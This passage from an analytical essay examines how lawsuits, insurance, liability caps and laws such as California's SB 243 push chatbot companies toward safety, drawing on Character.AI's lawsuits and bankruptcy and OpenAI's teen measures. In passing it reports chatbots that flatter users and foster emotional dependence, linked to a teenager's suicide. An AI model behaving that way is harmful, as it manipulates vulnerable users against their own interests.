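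However, most of the heart attacks and strokes that better blood pressure control prevents would have happened more than a year later, so ACCESS could appear only to add costs at first even if it later saves money. CMS can expand it only if it improves care without raising costs, or lowers costs without harming care. Unless CMS measures the control group's blood pressure, it will also know more about that group's medical bills than about its health. Because each organisation decides how much AI to use, the trial will test the payment method but can't isolate the effect of the AI.

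WISeR covers whole states, so evaluators will have to compare them with other states. Spending on the listed procedures will almost certainly fall, since the companies earn money by refusing them. Outcomes for the patients they refused are a more useful measure. Evaluators could use Medicare's bills to count how many of these patients later needed emergency care or surgery, and independent doctors could recheck a random sample of refusals and approvals. CMS could then deduct money for wrong refusals and wrong approvals, which would give the companies a financial reason to decide correctly.

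## Lawsuits, insurance and rules that bind every competitor

When Medicare pays for AI, it can include safety requirements in the payment terms. Consumer chatbots have no such payer, so people harmed by a chatbot can usually only sue. Lawsuits can make a deployer pay for harm that would otherwise cost it nothing, and insurance can turn the risk of those payments into a regular premium. A law that covers every competitor instead reduces what each company loses by being careful.

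### How liability enters the sum

Damages are a penalty tied to harm, the term that was zero in the hypothetical chatbot company's adoption sum. Its shortfall is $3,500 for each of the 20 serious harms that the feature prevents a month so, as with a fine, lawsuits make the feature worthwhile only if

chance that a victim wins × average damages > $3,500

With average damages of $100,000, at least 3.5% of victims would have to win.

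Now suppose only 1% win. The company pays $100,000 about once every five months, or $20,000 a month on average. An insurer might take over that risk for a premium of $25,000 a month, which also covers its own costs. But the premium rewards safety only if it falls when the company adopts the feature. If the insurer can't tell a safe chatbot from an unsafe one and charges both the same, an insured company has less reason to prevent harm than an uninsured one.

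### What malpractice suits did for patients

Anaesthesia is a well-known case in which insurance premiums fell as safety improved. In the early 1980s, anaesthetists at Harvard's teaching hospitals accounted for a far larger share of malpractice payouts than of insured doctors. A review of claims at the hospitals' shared insurer found that many injuries happened because nobody noticed in time that a patient was short of oxygen. In 1985 the hospitals began requiring anaesthetists to stay in the room throughout, check blood pressure and heart rate at least every five minutes, and monitor breathing and circulation continuously. The American Society of Anesthesiologists adopted similar national standards a year later. Claims fell, and the insurer lowered anaesthetists' premiums.

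John Eichhorn, who helped write the Harvard standards, later counted severe accidents among relatively healthy patients at these hospitals. There were 10 in 757,000 operations before the standards and one in 244,000 afterwards. At the old rate, there would have been about three among the later operations, so the fall to one could be luck. Devices that measure oxygen in the blood also spread during the same years, with or without standards.

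Anaesthesia was also an easy case. The insurer could see all the claims and check whether a monitor was in the room. Hospitals earned as much from a monitored operation as from an unmonitored one, so they only had to cover equipment and staff time.

Elsewhere in medicine the evidence is much weaker. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello et al., 2020) reviewed 37 studies, most of which found that doctors and hospitals facing a higher risk of lawsuits did not provide better care. One reason is that injured patients rarely sue. In a study of New York hospitals in 1984, fewer than 2% of patients injured by negligence filed a claim. Another reason is that doctors' premiums usually depend far more on their specialty and location than on their own record.

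Zabinski and Black, however, studied five states that capped malpractice damages in the mid-2000s and found more preventable injuries in their hospitals afterwards. Liability therefore probably affects care, but only slightly in ordinary conditions. If only 2% of the chatbot's victims sued and all of those won, average damages would have to exceed $175,000 to pay for the feature.

### The suits against Character.AI

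Character.AI lets people talk to AI versions of fictional characters, many created by other users. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google over the death of her 14-year-old son, who killed himself after long conversations with one of its chatbots. The same day, the company introduced changes meant to stop minors from having sexual conversations with its chatbots, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors* (2025).

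In May 2025 a federal judge let most of Garcia's claims go ahead. *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026) summarises the order from the court's docket. The judge declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the US Constitution. She also held that the app counts as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, such as a lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas its characters express. On that reasoning, a company is more exposed to liability for leaving out a safety feature than for what its model says. A model that flatters its users doesn't fit clearly into either category.

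No court later tested the ruling. The parties told the court in January 2026 that they had agreed to settle, and Garcia dropped the case for good on 15 October. A suit by two Texas families ended on 21 October. According to a filing in a New York case, the settlement covered many claimants. Its terms are not on the docket, so other companies can't use it to estimate what a similar harm would cost them. By 25 October 2026, Moen had found no case in which a court held a chatbot company liable for a death or injury.

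States have also begun to sue. Kentucky's suit against Character.AI in January 2026 was the first by a state over chatbot harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). State attorneys general have an advantage over families who sue, because consumer-protection law often lets them seek penalties without proving that a particular person was harmed.

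### The end of open-ended chats for minors

On 29 October 2025 Character.AI announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chats by 25 November. The company limited them to two hours a day at first and planned to reduce that over the following weeks (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). Teenagers could still make videos and stories with the characters. About 10% of Character.AI's roughly 20 million monthly users were under 18.

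To explain the change, the company cited news reports and questions from regulators in its announcement, quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025). But its chief executive, Karandeep Anand, told TIME that the lawsuits had nothing to do with the timing, and pointed to research on the risks of chatbots that flatter their users. His denial is weak evidence, because a company preparing for trial has good reason to avoid saying that a lawsuit made it change its product.

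The timing suggests that regulators provided the final push. The ban came a year after Garcia sued and five months after the judge let the case proceed. But in September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered Character.AI and six other companies to explain how their chatbots affect children, and in the week Character.AI announced the ban, two senators introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors. The effect of reputation is hard to separate from that of the lawsuits or regulators, since much of the bad publicity was about the lawsuits.

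Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families, called the ban a good first step. She told Nolan that it left in place the design features that make users emotionally dependent, which affect adults too.

### What the ban cost

Character.AI's accounts suggest that money was a weaker obstacle than it first appears. Its total monthly revenue never rose above $5.3 million, while computing cost $10 million a month in 2025. These figures come from a court declaration by its current chief executive, Colin Adams, as reported by 404 Media and relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026).

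If minors accounted for 10% of both revenue and computing, they brought in at most $530,000 a month and used $1 million of computing. Some of that computing presumably went to developing models and did not depend on how many people were chatting, but the ban would still have saved money if more than about 53% of the computing bill varied with use. Minors may have chatted more than their share, but that would raise both figures. The company may therefore have been losing money on the users it turned away, in which case the ban caused no monthly shortfall.

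Ending the chats could still hurt the company's prospects. Anand said that Generations Z and Alpha made up the core of its more than 6 million daily users, who spent an average of 70 to 80 minutes a day on the platform. A business that hopes to sell subscriptions to these users later loses potential customers by turning them away at 16. Anand accepted that some users would leave, and did not rule out bringing the chats back once the technology improved.

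There is no good public measure of how much use fell after the ban. Character.AI's files covered more than 21 million American accounts in November 2026, 2.1 million of them registered to minors, but an account can sit unused for years. By August 2026 the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, which it described as an improvement.

Character.ai filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai*, the company blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the filings name legal costs as a cause but describe the business as unsustainable even without them. This evidence does not establish that the ban or the lawsuits sank the company.

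The bankruptcy shows a limit on liability as a deterrent. A court can't collect more than a company has, which economists call the judgment-proof problem. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) reports that in the auction that followed, one buyer offered a little over $32 million for the platform and Disney offered $20 million for a licence and some legal claims. A company worth $52 million that risks causing $200 million of harm has, on paper, only $52 million to lose. The buyer, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, was incorporated on 13 November, and *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reports that Character.AI asked the court to keep its financial backer's identity secret. If the new owner has few assets of its own, lawsuits will deter it even less. Compulsory insurance would help, since an insurer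 could pay victims when the company couldn't.

### OpenAI's teenage users

The parents of a 16-year-old sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to his suicide. Three weeks later the company said it was building a system to estimate users' ages. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and in August the company launched a teen version of ChatGPT. At least six more states sued under consumer-protection law on 14 October. No court has ruled on any of the state suits.

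On 30 October OpenAI announced that ChatGPT will stop giving teenagers practical information about weapons and security systems, even when the question looks harmless (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks*). ChatGPT will also be able to end a chat with a user of any age if it shows signs of a fixation on violence. OpenAI also strengthened its age estimates, which draw on signals such as behaviour. Adults whom the system mistakes for teenagers can confirm their age through an outside company.

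A legal threat preceded each of these steps, and the October rules came 16 days after the largest group of suits. That is probably too little time to design such rules, so OpenAI likely started on them earlier. It has also reported more than 200 users to the police in three months, which suggests it had its own reasons to worry about violence.

The financial cost was probably small here too. When OpenAI announced its advertising plans in January 2026, it said it would not show ads to users it believed were under 18, so a teenager on the free plan who chats less costs it no advertising income and saves it some computing. Mistaking adults for teenagers could cost more. If the system made this mistake with 1% of a billion weekly users, 10 million adults would see no ads until they proved their age, and some would leave instead.

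Both companies acted before any court had awarded damages. This suggests that deployers respond to the prospect of lawsuits and new laws, at least when the victims are children, the stories are public and the users bring in little money. It is weaker evidence of what would happen with lonely adults, who see the ads.

### Insuring AI

A deployer that fears lawsuits can try to buy insurance, but general business insurers have been moving away from covering AI. Many older liability policies neither mention AI nor exclude it. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude injury, damage and some other claims arising from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion, which applies to almost any use of AI, for policies that protect directors and professional firms.

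Large AI companies find it hard to buy enough insurance. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of insurance for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources put the figure lower. Even $300 million is less than 1% of the revenue OpenAI projects for 2026.

Specialist insurers now cover some AI risks. Munich Re, a German insurer, has covered guarantees of AI performance since 2018. Armilla, a Canadian firm working with underwriters at Lloyd's of London, covers losses when a model performs worse than it did when the firm assessed it. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company audits AI agents against its own safety standard and arranges insurance for them. All three base the terms on a technical assessment, so safety can affect the price, but the insurers don't publish the size of any discounts.

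A small insurance discount could make it worthwhile for a support agent's deployer to hand risky cases to a person. The agent described earlier closed 2,000 risky cases a year and got 200 of them wrong, at a cost of $200 each. If its deployer were liable for those losses, an insurer that added 25% for its own costs would charge $50,000 a year. The rule that hands risky cases to a person costs the deployer $1,500 a year in lost margin, so a discount of just over 3% would cover it. The insurer would save far more than the discount cost it.

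A consumer chatbot is much harder to insure this way. An insurer can run test cases through a support agent and check the refunds, but a chatbot's harms are as hard to count as under shared savings, and nobody knows how much a jury would award for such a harm. Until a few large cases reach a verdict, insurers will have to guess, and when they guess, they tend to exclude the risk or charge every company a high price.

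### Capping liability inside agreed limits

Some researchers would use a limit on liability as a reward. In *Resourced Authority*, Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026) propose that the people affected by an AI agent decide together whether it may run. Supporters and objectors each put up money, and a formula gives more weight to the number of people on a side than to the size of their contributions. If the agent is approved, the chips it runs on enforce a fixed computing budget and produce an attestation, which is a record of which model ran and whether it stayed inside its permitted setting.

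The deployer puts up a bond. If the agent stays within the attested limits and still causes harm, the deployer loses the bond, which goes to the objectors who suffered the harm, and pays nothing more. Outside the limits there is no cap. In simplified form:

deployer's gain = benefit from running the agent − bond, if harm is verified − full liability, if outside the limits − cost of posting the bond

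Suppose an agent that manages a city's power use has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 million of damage. Without a cap, the deployer's expected liability is $100,000 a year. If joining caps its liability at a $2 million bond, the expected liability falls to $20,000 a year, so the deployer gains by joining if the limits cost it less than $80,000 a year.

However, the cap weakens the reason to take any safety measure that the limits don't already require. A measure that costs $50,000 a year and removes the risk completely is worth buying when the expected liability is $100,000, but not when a cap lowers it to $20,000. The cap therefore works only if the limits already require the measures that matter. Zabinski and Black found that preventable injuries increased after states capped malpractice damages, which suggests that this problem can occur in practice.

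Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that chips can prove which model ran but not whether it hurt anyone, so an audit or a court-like process has to decide that, subject to appeal. They list consumer chatbots among the poor fits, because the users don't form a defined community and the harm has little to do with how much computing they use. A shared laboratory or a city's power grid suits the scheme better. Someone with legal authority would also have to grant the cap, since a private agreement can't take away an outsider's right to sue.

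### Why a common rule costs each company less

Lawsuits and insurance raise the cost of leaving out a safety measure. A rule that applies to every company can also lower the cost of adding one. If a chatbot interrupts harmful conversations, users who dislike the interruptions can move to a rival that doesn't, unless the rule requires every chatbot to interrupt. Then they can only accept the interruptions or chat less.

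The hypothetical company lost $60,000 a month in margin from lower use and paid $10,000 to run the feature. Under a common rule, its shortfall is

lost margin × (1 − share of the lost use that went to rivals) + running cost

If half of the lost use had gone to rivals, that comes to $30,000 + $10,000, or $40,000 instead of $70,000.

| Share of lost use that went to rivals | Shortfall if the company acts alone | Shortfall under a common rule |
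|---|---|---|
| 0% | $70,000 | $70,000 |
| 25% | $70,000 | $55,000 |
| 50% | $70,000 | $40,000 |
| 75% | $70,000 | $25,000 |
| 100% | $70,000 | $10,000 |

Participants in the social media experiment that hid toxic posts spent less time on Facebook and more on sites such as Reddit, which gives some reason to think the share is substantial. But nobody has measured it for chatbots.

A common rule still leaves a shortfall, so companies will comply only if someone enforces the rule. Enforcement becomes easier, though, because each company gains less by cheating. At $40,000 a month, the shortfall is $2,000 for each harm prevented, so a regulator that detects one harm in ten needs a fine of $20,000 per detected harm instead of $35,000.

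This also explains why a company that has already acted may want regulation. Anand told TIME that it would be "really sad" if teenagers moved to platforms that took less responsibility, and welcomed the bill to ban AI companions for minors. A law would make rivals bear a cost that Character.AI had already accepted, which gives the company a selfish motive but doesn't make its argument wrong.

### California's companion-chatbot law

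California's SB 243, signed in October 2025 and in force since January 2026, is one of the first rules of this kind. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations and exempts, for example, those used only for customer service. A company that operates one must:

- tell users that they are talking to an AI, if a reasonable person might think otherwise
- keep and publish a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts, which includes referring users to crisis services
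- remind users it knows to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot is not human
- take reasonable steps to stop the chatbot producing sexual images for those minors or encouraging them to take part in sexual acts

Someone injured by a violation can sue for the greater of $1,000 per violation or the actual damage. That minimum makes small cases more attractive to lawyers.

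Most of these duties cost little. Character.AI's users spent an average of 70 to 80 minutes a day on the platform, so a reminder after three hours would reach only the heaviest users. They are probably the right people to reach, but a reminder is easy to dismiss. The hypothetical company could obey the whole law without adopting the feature that interrupts harmful conversations. The law therefore removes the small competitive penalty for reminders and crisis procedures but leaves the larger one for making a model agree with its users less.

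Little is known about compliance. From July 2027, companies must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how often they referred users to crisis services. Until then, outsiders can check only visible measures such as the notices and published procedures. Even the reports will count referrals rather than people kept safe, which is also the weakness of paying a fee for each crisis message.

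State officials have also used such laws to challenge the terms of a sale. In November 2026, 42 attorneys general asked the bankruptcy court to reject the proposed terms for selling Character.AI. Hong reports that they argued nobody could transfer the platform without the safeguards that companion-chatbot and consumer-protection laws require. At the time, the planned sale included chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts. Two days after Hong's report, the company said no under-18 accounts would go to the buyer. The court is due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December.

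Small operators are harder to reach. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) found that dozens of home-made chatbot sites had opened since larger companies came under pressure to tighten their safeguards. One of them, Seewa AI, told users that their conversations were encrypted, although the man who ran it could read every message. If a fifth of the users who would have left for rivals find a site that ignores the law, the hypothetical company's shortfall rises from $40,000 to $46,000, still far below $70,000. But the users who seek out such a site may be the ones most at risk.
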